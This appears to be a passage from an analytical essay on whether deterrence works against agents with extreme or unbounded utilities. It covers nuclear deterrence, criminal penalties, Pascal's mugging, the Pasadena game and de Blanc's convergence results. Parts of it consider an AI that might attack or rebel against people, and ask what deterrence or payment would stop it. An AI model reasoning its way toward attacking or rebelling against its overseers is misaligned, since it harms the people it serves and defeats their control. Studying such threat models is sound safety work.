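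If the loss is infinite, any chance of it above zero outweighs every finite benefit, and the critical risk falls to zero. But the same argument applies to every policy that carries some chance of extinction. Suppose, for illustration, that keeping nuclear weapons carries a 1% chance of extinction and abolishing them carries a 0.1% chance, because some state might rearm in secret and start a war. Both expected losses are infinite, so comparing expected utilities gives no reason to prefer abolition, even though it makes extinction ten times less likely.

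One way to repair Schell's argument is to choose the policy with the lowest chance of extinction and consider other goods only to break ties. This supports abolition in the example, but it would also support any sacrifice short of extinction to lower the risk by one in a trillion. The other way is to treat the loss as enormous but finite. Probabilities then matter again, and Schell can no longer treat the possibility of extinction as morally equal to its certainty. A small enough risk of extinction might be worth taking to avoid some other disaster.

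The scientific basis of the argument was also open to challenge. According to Brian Martin's essay *The fate of extinction arguments*, many people had believed for decades that a major nuclear war could kill most or all of humanity, but nobody had supported the belief with a detailed scientific argument. Martin, who wrote as an active member of the peace movement, calls Schell's the first carefully argued case that extinction was a significant possibility. Such doubts matter a lot to an agent weighing finite losses, but if the loss is infinite, they make no difference unless they reduce the probability to exactly zero.

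Schell was also making a moral demand, and governments might not act on it. An attacker that doesn't value the human future as he does may see only its own survival at stake.

### Bundy's existential deterrence

McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, argued that the mere ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons is enough to deter a nuclear attack. He called this existential deterrence. *What Deters?* (Barnett 2001) summarises the case. No attacker could be confident of destroying every enemy weapon in a first strike, because nobody knows exactly how reliable or accurate the missiles are, how many targets would survive, or whether the enemy would launch on warning. At least one weapon would probably get through, and that prospect is supposed to be enough to deter an attack.

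The probability that matters to the attacker is that at least one weapon gets through, which can be high even when each weapon's chance is small. Suppose the defender has 100 weapons, each with a 5% chance of surviving the attack and reaching its target. If those chances are independent, the probability that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 99.4%. The attacker must also consider whether the defender would fire. Even a one-in-ten chance of that would deter an attacker that considered the loss of a city more than about nine times as bad as victory was good.

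Stansfield Turner, a former director of the CIA, proposed removing warheads from their missiles and storing them at least 300 miles away. He assumed that the prospect of a single nuclear explosion would deter other states because it deters the United States. Barnett, of the US Naval War College, objects that adversaries may have different thresholds of pain. He points out that Germany and Japan fought on through devastating bombing in the Second World War. Soviet Russia gave up 34% of its population and 54% of its industry under the Treaty of Brest-Litovsk in 1918.

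These cases are weaker evidence than they look, because they show that governments can endure great losses once a war is under way, not that they would have started one expecting such losses. Barnett's warning about small arsenals is more persuasive. If a country stores a few warheads in known places, an enemy could be tempted to try to destroy them all, which would remove the high probability on which Bundy's argument depends.

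Ford (2026) describes a wider disagreement of the same kind. The strategist Keith Payne says that Schelling, Kenneth Waltz and others hold an "easy" view of deterrence, that all rational leaders see the dangers of nuclear war in roughly the same way. If they do, similar threats should work on all of them. An agent at its utility floor would be a clear exception, since it could agree with the deterrer about every probability and still have nothing to fear.

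We can't tell from the absence of nuclear war since 1945 whether leaders held back out of fear, had no wish to attack or were simply lucky. Weiner (2023) contrasts the belief that calm judgment and technical safeguards prevented disaster in past crises with the scholar Benoît Pelopidas's view that luck was a large part of the reason. If the chance of nuclear war had been 1% a year, the probability of eighty years without one would still have been about 45%. At 10% a year it would have been about 0.02%, so the record is strong evidence against a very high annual risk. Schelling similarly argues that a crisis may have been dangerous even if it passed without war, just as surviving one round of Russian roulette doesn't make the game safe.

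### Kavka on threats and uncertainty

The philosopher Gregory Kavka asked how it could be right to threaten something that it would be wrong to do. In *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence* (1987), he observes that intending to retaliate may prevent a serious offence without harming anyone, although retaliating would be wrong. Kroon (1996), in *Deterrence and the Fragility of Rationality*, sets out the conditions of what Kavka calls a "special deterrent situation". In such a situation, the threat is very likely to prevent the offence, the harms on both sides are very large, and a calculation of consequences strongly favours having the intention. But if the offence happens anyway, there are conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate.

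Kavka concludes that a fully rational and morally good agent could not form the intention to retaliate, even though forming it would be right. Such an agent would know that it had no reason to retaliate after an attack. Kroon accepts that retaliation would be irrational but argues that a rational agent can still sincerely intend it. David Gauthier once argued that retaliation could itself be rational if it followed from a rational threat, but he later abandoned this view.

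An attacker that agreed with Kavka might expect a rational deterrer to give in, but a retaliatory threat can still work if the attacker has some doubt about this. A 1% perceived chance of retaliation is too small to deter an attacker with L = 19G, whose critical risk is 5%, but far more than enough if L is a million times G. An attacker with that much to lose would be restrained by small doubts about whether the deterrer is as rational or moral as it seems.

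Kavka also considered whether a superpower should practise nuclear deterrence at all. In his account, deterrence risks nuclear war, while giving it up carries a larger risk of a lesser disaster, domination by the rival. He thought expected utility a poor guide here because nobody has reliable figures for the probabilities or the harms. The maximin rule, which picks the option with the least bad worst outcome, would reject deterrence however small the risk of war. Kavka proposed instead choosing the option least likely to lead to a disaster of either kind. On his assumptions, that makes nuclear deterrence permissible from a utilitarian point of view.

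Kavka's rule has the opposite fault to Schell's argument, because it ignores how much worse one disaster may be than the other. Suppose, using invented figures, that deterrence brings a 2% chance of nuclear war, disarmament brings a 20% chance of domination, and neither brings any other risk. The rule favours deterrence, but if war is more than ten times as bad as domination, disarmament has the lower expected loss. The rule is therefore most convincing when the two disasters are roughly comparable, and extinction might not be comparable to anything else.

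Discussing the debate over whether it was better to be "red or dead", McMahan (1986) points out that every policy carries some risk of both Soviet domination and nuclear war. This does not refute Kavka, who compares risks rather than certain outcomes, but his conclusion does depend on deterrence lowering the total chance of disaster.

### Whether severe penalties restrain people

Criminal law offers some evidence on whether people respond to small chances of large losses. Schelling noticed that a deterrer can weaken a threat either by making punishment less likely or by making it smaller, and that the two can come to the same thing. The economist Gary Becker built a theory of crime on a similar trade-off. In *Crime and Punishment* (1968), he describes an offender whose income after a successful crime is Y, and who pays a penalty f if convicted, which happens with probability p. The offender's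 expected utility is:

p·U(Y − f) + (1 − p)·U(Y)

For a risk-neutral offender, only the expected penalty p·f (the probability of punishment times the fine) matters. A 10% chance of a $1,000 fine deters him as much as a 0.1% chance of a $100,000 fine. A state could therefore save money on police and courts by catching few offenders and punishing them very heavily. A risk-averse offender would find the larger, less likely fine worse. Becker also noted that if the certainty of punishment deters more than its severity, as many people believed, his model implies that offenders prefer risk.

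Later research generally supports the belief about certainty. In his 2013 review, *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century*, the criminologist Daniel Nagin found much more consistent evidence that the certainty of being caught deters crime than that longer sentences do, particularly when sentences are already long.

Two natural experiments suggest how large these effects are. After the London bombings of July 2005, the police moved many officers into central London for about six weeks. Draca, Machin and Witt (2011), in *Panic on the Streets of London*, compared crime there with crime in outer London and estimated that 10% more policing reduced crime by about 3% to 4%. Lee and McCrary (2017), in *The Deterrence Effect of Prison*, studied young people in Florida, where courts punish offenders much more severely from the age of 18. They estimated that the odds of offending fell by only 2% at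 that birthday, and calculated from this that a 10% longer sentence would reduce offending among the young by at most 1.3%.

The two estimates are an imperfect test of Becker's trade-off. Extra officers make some crimes harder to commit, as well as more likely to lead to arrest, and teenagers may be unusually insensitive to long sentences. Severe penalties can have a larger effect on adults who face them directly. Under California's "three strikes" law, a third conviction could bring 25 years to life in prison. *Does Three Strikes Deter?* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2007) compared people convicted of two strike offences with people tried for two but convicted of only one. It estimated that the law reduced felony arrests in the first group by 17% to 20%.

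This is evidence that people in general do not treat a severe, unlikely punishment as a full substitute for a milder, likelier one, but it does not show why. Offenders may ignore small chances, like the people in Wilkinson's examples who would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of catastrophe. They may also misjudge the odds, or care so little about the distant future that the tenth year of a sentence hardly matters to them. In that last case, doubling the sentence less than doubles the loss in utility, so the offender may still be maximising expected utility.

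A deterrer facing human beings can reasonably conclude that it should not rely on making an unlikely punishment more severe, but this conclusion does not carry over to a fanatical agent. Ordinary crime involves chances of arrest measured in percentages and penalties no worse than imprisonment or death, so no study of it tests a one-in-a-trillion chance of an unlimited loss. An agent that is fanatical about losses responds to such a chance by definition. These studies also can't show whether a particular AI or government is fanatical in this way, or whether it has anything enormous to lose.

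## Whether the two tiny chances cancel out

An attack may bring both a tiny chance of an enormous gain and a tiny chance of an enormous loss. If these cancel out, only the attack's ordinary consequences matter, and ordinary deterrence is restored. They could cancel because the expected gain and loss happen to be equal, or because an agent with no information about such remote chances has to treat them as equal. Cancellation is easily confused with the claim that the gains and losses have no definite sum. That would not restore deterrence, because the total would still be undefined after the agent added the ordinary consequences.

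### Exact balance

The agent attacks if Δp·G > Δq·L + c, where Δp and Δq are the amounts by which attacking raises the chances of the gain G and the loss L, and c is the ordinary cost. The tails cancel only if

**Δp·G = Δq·L**

The condition for attacking then becomes 0 > c, so the agent refrains from any attack that has an ordinary cost. The gain and the loss can cancel even if the gain is a thousand times less likely, as long as it is also a thousand times larger.

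When the stakes are enormous, two nearly equal terms can still differ by far more than an ordinary cost. Suppose, for illustration, that the gain term is 10¹⁸ and the loss term is smaller by one part in a million. The difference is 10¹², a million times an ordinary cost of 10⁶, so the agent attacks. That cost could change the decision only if the two terms agreed to within one part in a trillion. If G and L were both a thousand times larger, the terms would have to agree to within one part in a quadrillion.

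Δp depends largely on the deterrer's defences, Δq on its weapons and resolve, and G and L on the agent's preferences. An exact balance would therefore be a coincidence, unless the agent's ignorance somehow guarantees it.

### Many gods and many muggers

The idea that unknown chances balance each other has a long history in the debate over Pascal's Wager, the seventeenth-century argument that it is prudent to believe in God. *Waging War on Pascal's Wager* (Hájek 2003) restates the argument in modern terms. Wagering for God brings infinite utility if God exists and finite utility if not, while wagering against brings finite utility either way. So if the probability that God exists is above zero, wagering for God has infinite expected utility, and wagering against has only finite expected utility.

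Denis Diderot objected that there may be more than one god. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal’s Wager* mention a "perverse master", who punishes those who wager for him and rewards those who don't. If there is any chance that he exists, refusing to wager also has infinite expected utility. A machine that gave people infinite pleasure whatever they believed would raise the same difficulty without involving a god.

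This objection works even if the rival gods are not equally likely, because infinity multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite. But if the prizes are finite, and one god offers 10⁴⁰ units of utility for belief while another offers the same for disbelief, an agent that maximises expected utility does what the more likely god rewards, however small the difference in probability.

In the thought experiment known as Pascal's mugging, an unarmed mugger asks Pascal for his wallet, which holds ten livres, and promises to use magic to repay him with an enormous but finite reward. *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger* (Hiller and Hasan 2023) continues the story as a dialogue. Suppose Pascal thinks there is a one-in-10-quadrillion chance that the mugger will deliver 1,000 quadrillion days of bliss. The offer is then worth 100 days of bliss in expectation, so it seems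 he should hand over the wallet. But a stranger points out that someone else in the alley might give Pascal the same reward for keeping it. The mugger calls this possibility outlandish, but it is no more outlandish than his own offer.

Hiller and Hasan's rule applies when a remote chance becomes salient, meaning that the agent has included it in its calculations. The agent may discount this chance if it realises that a symmetrical chance it had overlooked cancels it. It may discount a whole series of salient chances only if it can pair them one to one with an overlooked series. Hiller and Hasan don't think that people may ignore small probabilities in general. In their view, the mugger tricks the agent by drawing attention to the remote chances on only one side of the choice.

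The rule makes Δp zero for an attack, because an enormous gain of any given size is as likely to follow restraint as to follow an attack. Attacking therefore does not improve the agent's prospects. A perverse master who punished attackers would instead add a loss term, Δq·L, which would cancel the gain term, Δp·G, only if the two were equal.

### How small a difference breaks the symmetry

Suppose an agent assigns a probability of 10⁻²⁰ to an enormous gain if it attacks, and 0.999999 × 10⁻²⁰ to an equal gain if it refrains. The probabilities differ by only 10⁻²⁶, but if the gain is worth 10⁴⁰, that difference gives attacking an advantage of 10¹⁴ in expected value. This is a hundred million times an ordinary loss of 10⁶ from attacking. The loss could decide the matter only if the two probabilities agreed to within one part in 10¹⁴.

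Hiller and Hasan's stranger argues that Pascal, from his own position, has no reason to assign more expected value to one set of remote chances than to the other. Having no reason to favour either side does sometimes justify treating the two as exactly equal. If somebody knows only that one of two identical boxes contains a prize, she should give each box a probability of exactly one half. This holds even if she is unsure how the organiser chose the box, as long as a bias towards the left box is just as likely as an equal bias towards the right.

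But a single faintly relevant fact, such as a scratch on one box, can make the probabilities unequal. An agent deciding whether to start a war knows many such facts. It may not know which outcome they favor, but that doesn't make the probabilities equal. If it can say only that their difference lies between −10⁻²⁶ and 10⁻²⁶, the expected advantage of attacking lies between −10¹⁴ and 10¹⁴. The agent can't tell from this range whether to attack, and it has no reason to favor zero over the other values.

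The mugger's promise is itself relevant, and he asks Pascal whether his word counts for anything. Hiller and Hasan reply that a being with extraordinary powers would probably not bother with a wallet, so the request is evidence that he lacks them. This is a good reason to refuse, but it doesn't show that the chances are equal. If the request makes a reward for paying less likely than a reward for refusing, the tiny chances of huge rewards favour refusing by an enormous margin. Pascal keeps his wallet, but tiny probabilities still determine his choice. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who first described Pascal's mugging in 2007, denied that rival chances solve the problem, as Hiller and Hasan acknowledge.

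### Whether a military threat leaves any symmetry

A state with missiles on submarines is normally more likely to fire them at a country that has attacked it than at one that has not. A country considering an attack therefore can't claim that it is equally likely to be fired on whether or not it attacks.

Hiller and Hasan discuss a similar case, in which their mugger points out that any likely event can be divided into many unlikely ones. He might knock Pascal out in slightly more than ten seconds, or a quadrillionth of a second after that, and so on, and the chance of a blow at any one instant is tiny. If Pascal ignored all these chances, he would ignore the whole danger. The stranger answers that moving away makes each of them smaller and would not expose Pascal to a matching set of blows. So Pascal should count them, and he steps back. By the same reasoning, an attacker should count retaliation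 even if it is very unlikely at any given moment.

The best reply is that missiles destroy cities and governments, which falls far short of a loss of 10⁴⁰. An agent can count this damage among the ordinary losses of war. To reach 10⁴⁰, it has to imagine something much stranger, such as hidden observers of the war who punish aggressors on a cosmic scale. Knowing about submarines hardly helps it judge whether such observers would rather punish attackers or those who hold back. The symmetry argument might then fail for the familiar part of the threat but still succeed for the part with enormous stakes.

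This reply is fairly persuasive about hidden observers, but less so when the strange outcome depends on a familiar one. In Salamon's wormhole example, victory or defeat would determine which experiments the agent could run, so attacking changes the chance of the enormous gain in a way the agent can partly predict. Even with hidden observers, the agent has some evidence, because most human moral codes condemn unprovoked attacks, and this might hint faintly at what other minds would punish. If that hint changed one of the agent's probabilities by one part in a million, it would produce the 10¹⁴ difference in the earlier example.

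### Gains and losses with no definite sum

An agent that considers ever stranger possibilities may face an endless series of gains and losses, each less likely and larger than the one before. To find the expected utility of an attack, it multiplies the utility of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results. Vallentyne and Lauwers (2014) explain in *Decision theory without finite standard expected value* that whether the results have a definite sum depends on what the positive ones and the negative ones add up to separately.

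| Total of the weighted gains | Total of the weighted losses | Expected utility of attacking |
|---|---|---|
| Finite | Finite | Gains minus losses |
| Infinite | Finite | Plus infinity |
| Finite | Infinite | Minus infinity |
| Infinite | Infinite | Undefined |

*Vexing expectations* (Nover and Hájek 2004) introduced the Pasadena game, which shows why the last row isn't a tie between two infinite quantities, though it might look like one. A player tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. If this takes n tosses, the player wins 2ⁿ/n if n is odd and loses that amount if n is even.

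| Toss on which heads first appears | Probability | Payoff | Probability × payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | +2 | +1 |
| 2 | 1/4 | −2 | −1/2 |
| 3 | 1/8 | +8/3 | +1/3 |
| 4 | 1/16 | −4 | −1/4 |
| 5 | 1/32 | +32/5 | +1/5 |

Suppose instead that each row is a possible result of an attack, refraining is worth 0, and the payoffs already include the ordinary losses from attacking. Added in this order, the series 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + … converges to the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69, so the agent should attack.

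But the agent could add the same terms in another order. If it repeatedly takes a gains and then b losses, working through each list from the start, the total is

**ln 2 + ½ ln(a/b)**

| Order of addition | Total | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| One gain, then one loss | About 0.69 | Attacks |
| Two gains, then one loss | About 1.04 | Attacks |
| One gain, then four losses | 0 | Indifferent |
| One gain, then nine losses | About −0.41 | Refrains |

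The attack is the same in every row, and each order of addition uses every term exactly once. The tails appear to cancel in the third row only because of the order in which the terms are added.

Riemann's rearrangement theorem, which *A Puzzle About Sums* illustrates with the same series, explains how this is possible. The gains alone (1 + 1/3 + 1/5 + …) add up to infinity, and so do the losses. To reach a total of 100, for example, the agent adds gains until the total passes 100, then losses until it falls below 100, then gains again, and so on. The terms shrink toward zero, so the overshoots do too. The agent can reach any total this way, or make the total grow without limit.

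One response is to insist that the possible results have a natural order. Nover and Hájek reject this even for their game, in which the tosses follow one another in time. The response is weaker for a war, since its possible results could be listed by date, probability or severity. Nover and Hájek also reject proposals to confine decision theory to finitely many possible states or to bounded utility. They think decision theory should offer guidance about the game but doesn't.

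A deterrer can't fix the problem with a larger ordinary penalty, because the expected utility of attacking is still undefined if the agent loses a further 10 units whatever the result. The deterrer also can't predict the agent's choice by assuming that the agent is rational. *Strong and weak expectations* (Easwaran 2008) reports Terrence Fine's proof that one can assign any value to the Pasadena game without violating a certain standard set of axioms for decision theory. One agent might therefore value such an attack at 5 and another at −5, and both would satisfy the axioms.

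### De Blanc's results

The Pasadena game is an artificial example, but for one idealised kind of agent the problem is unavoidable. Peter de Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, considers an agent in an unknown environment that takes whole numbers as inputs and returns whole numbers as outputs. He makes three main assumptions:

1. The agent gives a positive probability to every computable environment that fits its observations, meaning every one that a computer program could simulate.
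2. If one lists the programs in order, the probabilities of these environments stay above some positive lower limit that is itself computable from a program's place in the list.
3. Utility depends on the environment's outputs, and its size is at least that of some computable function that grows without limit.

In the proof, de Blanc defines B(n) as the largest number that any of the first n programs produces. B(n) exceeds any given computable function infinitely often. For each program, de Blanc then constructs an environment whose output has a utility, positive or negative, at least as large in magnitude as the number the program produces. By the second assumption, the probabilities of these environments can't shrink faster than some computable rate, but their utilities grow as fast as B. The product of probability and utility is therefore at least 1 or at most −1 infinitely often, and a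 series with infinitely many terms of that size can't converge. Under the assumptions about probability, therefore, a computable utility function has convergent expected utilities only if it is bounded.

*Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc 2009) extends the argument to an agent that acts and observes repeatedly. The agent evaluates policies, which are rules for choosing each action from what has happened so far, and its utility depends on everything it will ever perceive. Suppose this utility is computable. If it has no upper limit, the expected utility of every policy is either plus infinity or undefined. If it has no lower limit, the expected utility is either minus infinity or undefined, and if it has neither limit, the expected utility is always undefined.

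Refraining from attack is also a policy, so an agent whose utility has neither a ceiling nor a floor can't compare attacking with refraining. An agent that only wants more resources has a utility floor, which keeps its total losses finite, so its expected utility is plus infinity whether it attacks or not.

De Blanc discusses four ways to escape this result. First, the agent could care about the world itself rather than its own perceptions. De Blanc calls the assumption that it cares only about its perceptions perhaps the most questionable in the paper, and compares it to the idea that people care only about their perceptions of their families. The theorem therefore does not cover an agent that wants actual territory, although that agent's expected utilities may still fail to converge. Second, the agent's utility could be uncomputable. For example, if the utility of a sequence were the length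 of the shortest program that produces it, utility would be unbounded but its expectation would be finite. Third, the agent could consider fewer environments. Fourth, its utility could be bounded, which de Blanc suggests may be the simplest solution.

No government considers every computable environment, and no AI system that has to finish its calculations could. The results therefore don't show that a real attacker would have undefined expected utilities. But they give reason to doubt that an unbounded agent would reach a stable view of an attack by considering more and more possibilities, because each new one could reverse its choice.

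### Infinite payoffs and mixed strategies

Hájek has another objection to Pascal's Wager, which applies even if there is only one possible god. Suppose you use what he calls a mixed strategy, tossing a coin and wagering for God only if it lands heads. This halves your chance of an infinite reward, but half of infinity is still infinity. The same calculation works if you wager for God only when a die lands on six, or when a meteor tunnels through a mountain. Whatever you do, even if you go for a beer, there is some chance that you will end up wagering for God. Every action therefore has infinite expected utility, and Pascal's argument gives no reason to prefer one to another.

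An attacker with an infinite prize is in the same position. Suppose an agent assigns infinite utility to ruling the universe. Attacking now gives it a 90% chance of success, while waiting gives it a one-in-a-billion chance of gaining control later. Both options have infinite expected utility. If the deterrer strengthens its defences and reduces the 90% to 1%, attacking still has infinite expected utility. Threats therefore don't deter this agent, but it also has no reason to attack rather than wait.

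Infinite punishments fail for a similar reason. If the deterrer threatens an infinite loss but might also inflict it by mistake on an agent that refrains, attacking and refraining both have an expected utility of minus infinity, as in Schell's argument about extinction. If attacking carries some chance of an infinite gain and some chance of an infinite loss, its expected utility is undefined.

Hájek concludes that something must be wrong with either decision theory or this use of infinite utilities, because practical reasoning is clearly not useless. A real agent that treated a prize as infinitely valuable would probably still prefer a 90% chance of it to a one-in-a-billion chance. Philosophers have tried to justify that preference with several repairs.

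### Repairs that rank actions by the chance of the prize

Hájek discusses Schlesinger's proposal to break ties between infinite expectations by choosing the action most likely to secure the prize. Under this rule, an agent facing one infinite prize and no infinite punishment attacks if attacking is more likely than waiting to secure the prize. A deterrer can prevent the attack by denial, for instance by making defeat so likely that the agent has a better chance of the prize if it waits. Threatening a finite punishment works only if attacking and waiting are exactly equally likely to secure the prize.

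Hájek also considers measuring utility with surreal numbers, which include infinite numbers that behave much like ordinary ones. Half of an infinite surreal number is smaller than the whole, so a coin toss for the prize is worth less than the prize itself. Let ω be such a number, and suppose that conquest is worth ω and ruin −ω. The advantage of attacking over refraining is then

**(Δp − Δq)·ω − c**

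The agent attacks whatever the finite cost if Δp exceeds Δq by any ordinary positive amount, even 10⁻¹⁰⁰, and refrains whatever the ordinary benefit if Δq is larger. The ordinary cost matters only if the two are exactly equal. With the repair, the agent can compare attacking with refraining, but cancellation is even harder than with finite stakes, where c determines the choice if the mismatch is small enough.

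*Taking stock of infinite value* (Bartha 2007) instead proposes relative utilities, which compare two outcomes by the ratio of how much better each is than a baseline. If certain conquest counts as 1, then a 50% chance of conquest counts as one half and any finite gain counts as 0. If there are no infinite losses, the agent again chooses the action with the best chance of conquest. Bartha notes Hájek's finding that earlier reformulations of the Wager were unfaithful to Pascal, but this doesn't matter for an attacker's reasoning.

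### Cutting off gains and losses at the same size

The Pasadena game has only finite payoffs, so it needs a different solution. Easwaran suggests valuing the game by its average payoff over many plays. As the number of plays grows, the probability that this average is close to ln 2 approaches 1. Easwaran calls ln 2 the game's weak expectation because the average doesn't converge in the stronger sense that applies to ordinary gambles.

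Vallentyne and Lauwers, who adopt the proposal, describe how to calculate it. They set a cut-off, ignore all gains and losses larger than that, and find the expected value of the rest. They then raise the cut-off indefinitely and see whether the results approach a single number. This limit is a principal value, the subject of Easwaran's later paper *Principal Values and Weak Expectations* (2014). For a weak expectation to exist, extreme payoffs must also be rare enough that the probability of a gain or loss larger than x, multiplied by x, approaches zero as x grows.

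The Pasadena game passes both tests, with a value of about 0.69. Suppose its payoffs describe an attack, leaving out the attack's ordinary harms to the agent. The agent then attacks if those harms total less than 0.69 and refrains if they total more. A modest penalty can therefore deter the agent, even though the possible gains and losses have no upper limit.

However, this result depends on the exact sizes of the gains and losses. Vallentyne and Lauwers show that if every gain is 1% larger and the losses stay the same, the weak expectation becomes infinite. An agent that followed it would then attack despite any finite loss from doing so. If every loss were 1% larger instead, the agent would never attack. To predict whether an agent would attack, the deterrer would have to know very precisely how the agent values extreme outcomes.

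Gains and losses may not cancel out even when they match perfectly. Vallentyne and Lauwers describe a gamble with a 1/4 chance each of winning and losing 4, a 1/8 chance each of winning and losing 8, and so on. Each gain contributes 1 to the total and each loss −1. With the same cut-off for both, the total is always 0, so the tails seem to cancel. But if the cut-off for losses is twice as high as the cut-off for gains, the sum includes one extra loss and the total is −1. The gamble fails the test for rare extremes, so it has no weak expectation, and Vallentyne and Lauwers decline to give it a value of 0.

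The appeal to repeated plays is also doubtful for an agent that will attack only once. An attacker that could lose everything the first time has little reason to care about the average result of many attacks. In *Expectations and choiceworthiness*, Alexander (2011) uses a modified Pasadena game to argue that a weak expectation may be a very poor measure of the value of a single play.

### Comparing attack and restraint state by state

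The philosopher Mark Colyvan's repair compares two options without valuing either on its own. As Vallentyne and Lauwers explain it, the method subtracts one option's payoff from the other's in each possible state of the world, then takes the expected value of the differences. In one of their examples, both options have infinite expected value. The second pays 0.2 less than the first in a state with probability 1/2, and 1 more in every other state. The expected difference is −0.1 + 0.5 = 0.4, so the second option is better.

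Comparing attacking with refraining state by state is useful when an attack leaves the enormous stakes unchanged. Suppose there is an endless series of chances that strange physics will make everyone vastly better or worse off, whether or not there is a war. If attacking leaves the agent 5 units worse off in every state, the strange outcomes cancel when the agent subtracts the value of one option from the other, and it refrains. It doesn't have to assume that the unknown gains and losses balance each other, because within each state the same gain or loss occurs under both options.

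The method gives no answer if attacking changes which states bring the enormous payoffs. Suppose a gamble offers an endless series of possible gains, each twice as large and half as likely as the last, and an unseen coin decides whether the agent gets this gamble by attacking or by refraining. The two options have identical prospects, and their outcomes can be paired one to one, as Hiller and Hasan require. But the differences between the options' payoffs in each state form the same kind of gamble as the matched gains and losses above. Vallentyne and Lauwers therefore consider such options incomparable rather than equally good. On their view, a small ordinary disadvantage would not settle the choice even if attacking and refraining were perfectly symmetrical.

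Many decision theorists would reject that conclusion, since two options with the same probabilities of the same payoffs seem equally good. They would also accept stochastic dominance, the principle that one option is better than another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value and more likely to reach some. An agent who follows this principle refrains from attacking in the coin example if attacking has any ordinary downside, so perfect symmetry restores deterrence.

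In *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, Russell (2021) shows that stochastic dominance has an unwelcome consequence too. He considers a lottery W, which creates 2, 4, 8, ... happy lives with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, .... Lotteries X and Y each create 1, 3, 7, ... happy lives with the same probabilities, so W is better than either. But Russell makes the results of X and Y depend on W's result and an extra coin toss. If the coin lands heads, X creates one life and Y creates twice as many lives as W, minus one. If it lands tails, X and Y change places. In every state, X and Y together create as many lives as two copies of W.

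Russell calls the principle that adding the same distant lottery to two options never changes which is better "separability". If it holds, two copies of W must be better than X and Y together, although both combinations give the same outcome in every state. An agent therefore can't accept both separability and stochastic dominance for lotteries like these. Colyvan's method satisfies separability, because anything added to both options disappears in the subtraction, but it can't rank W above X. If refraining were like W and attacking like X, the method would give the agent no reason to refrain. An agent that kept stochastic dominance would refrain, but its decisions about other attacks might depend on lotteries in distant galaxies that no war could affect.

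## Which side prevails when the two do not cancel

When the stakes are enormous and the two tails differ, an agent that maximises expected utility acts on the larger of Δp·G and Δq·L. Which is larger depends on whether the agent's utility has a ceiling or a floor, how quickly gains and losses become less likely as they grow, and what might happen to the agent if it held back.

### Ceilings and floors on utility

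An agent that maximises expected utility may have a ceiling on its utility, a floor, both or neither.

| Utility | Example | Effect of very long odds |
|---|---|---|
| No ceiling and no floor | An AI that wants blue paperclips and hates red ones, counting each equally | Tempted and restrained |
| A floor but no ceiling | An agent that wants only resources and values every unit equally | Tempted |
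| A ceiling but no floor | A CARA agent whose wealth can fall without limit | Restrained |
| A ceiling and a floor | A CARA agent whose wealth can't fall below zero | Neither, once the odds are long enough |

In the second and third rows, the shape of the agent's utility function alone determines which tail can dominate. The agent's utility can fall no further than its lower bound if it is punished and rise no further than its upper bound if it wins.

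CARA stands for constant absolute risk aversion. An agent with this attitude to risk has the utility function

**u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw)**

where w is its wealth and α is a positive number that sets how cautious it is. The table uses α = 0.01 per dollar, the running example in *Risk-Averse AIs*.

| Wealth, w | Utility |
|---|---|
| $1,000 | 0.99995 |
| $100 | 0.63 |
| $0 | 0 |
| −$100 | −1.72 |
| −$1,000 | About −22,000 |
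| −$2,000 | About −485 million |

As wealth rises, utility approaches 1 but never reaches it. Below zero wealth, utility falls exponentially and has no lower limit. The function therefore makes an agent fanatical about losses only if wealth can fall without limit. When *Risk-Averse AIs* calculates what people would have to pay an AI not to rebel, it assumes that a failed rebellion leaves the AI with $0, so the AI's utility always lies between 0 and 1.

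An appendix to the same report removes the floor and defines w as the number of blue paperclips minus the number of red ones. The AI turns down a gamble that would almost certainly produce blue paperclips, no matter how many, because of a one-in-100-million chance of 2,000 red ones. The blue paperclips can add at most 1 to expected utility, while the red ones subtract about 4.85, so the gamble is worse than having no paperclips of either colour.

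If an agent with constant absolute risk aversion (CARA) α starts from zero and could lose R, it will accept at most an e^(−αR) chance of that loss, even for an unlimited prize. With α = 0.01 and R = 2,000, the limit is about one in 485 million. At this α, each additional 230 units of possible loss divides the limit by ten.

By the same formula, a tiny chance of loss can deter even an agent whose utility has both a ceiling and a floor. Suppose a CARA agent with α = 0.01 has $5,000 and would lose all of it if an attack failed. Its utility is already within 2 × 10⁻²² of the ceiling, so it refuses any attack whose chance of failure is higher than that. *Against Anti-Fanaticism* (Tarsney 2023) makes the general point that bounded utility does not stop an agent from giving great weight to small shifts in probability between very good and very bad outcomes. The last row of the first table is still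 correct, because a 10⁻²³ chance of failure would not deter this agent. But a deterrer might never be able to distinguish this agent from one that is strictly fanatical about losses.

### How quickly the probabilities fall

If utility has neither a ceiling nor a floor, its shape doesn't determine which tail is larger. That depends on how fast probability declines as the stakes increase.

A simple model gives each stake x between 1 and some maximum M the probability density a·x^(−1−a), and puts the tiny remaining probability, M^(−a), on no stake at all. The smaller the exponent a, the more slowly the probabilities fall. For a below 1, the expected stake is

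**(a / (1 − a)) · (M^(1−a) − 1)**

Let a be 0.5 for gains and 0.7 for losses. A gain 100 times larger is then about 10 times less likely, while a loss 100 times larger is about 25 times less likely. With M = 10³⁰, the expected gain is about 10¹⁵ and the expected loss is about 2.3 × 10⁹. In the table below, attacking carries a small chance of a gain drawn from the gain distribution, a small chance of a loss drawn from the loss distribution, and an ordinary loss of 100. All figures are invented.

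| Chance of a gain | Chance of a loss | M | Gain term | Loss term | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻¹² | 10⁻¹² | 10³⁰ | 1,000 | 0.0023 | Attacks |
| 10⁻¹² | 10⁻⁶ | 10³⁰ | 1,000 | 2,300 | Refrains |
| 10⁻¹² | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁶⁰ | 10¹⁸ | 2.3 × 10¹² | Attacks |

Making losses a million times more likely reverses the agent's choice. Raising the maximum stake, M, to 10⁶⁰ reverses it again, but a much smaller increase is enough. The gain term exceeds the loss term once M passes roughly 7 × 10³¹, about 70 times its original value.

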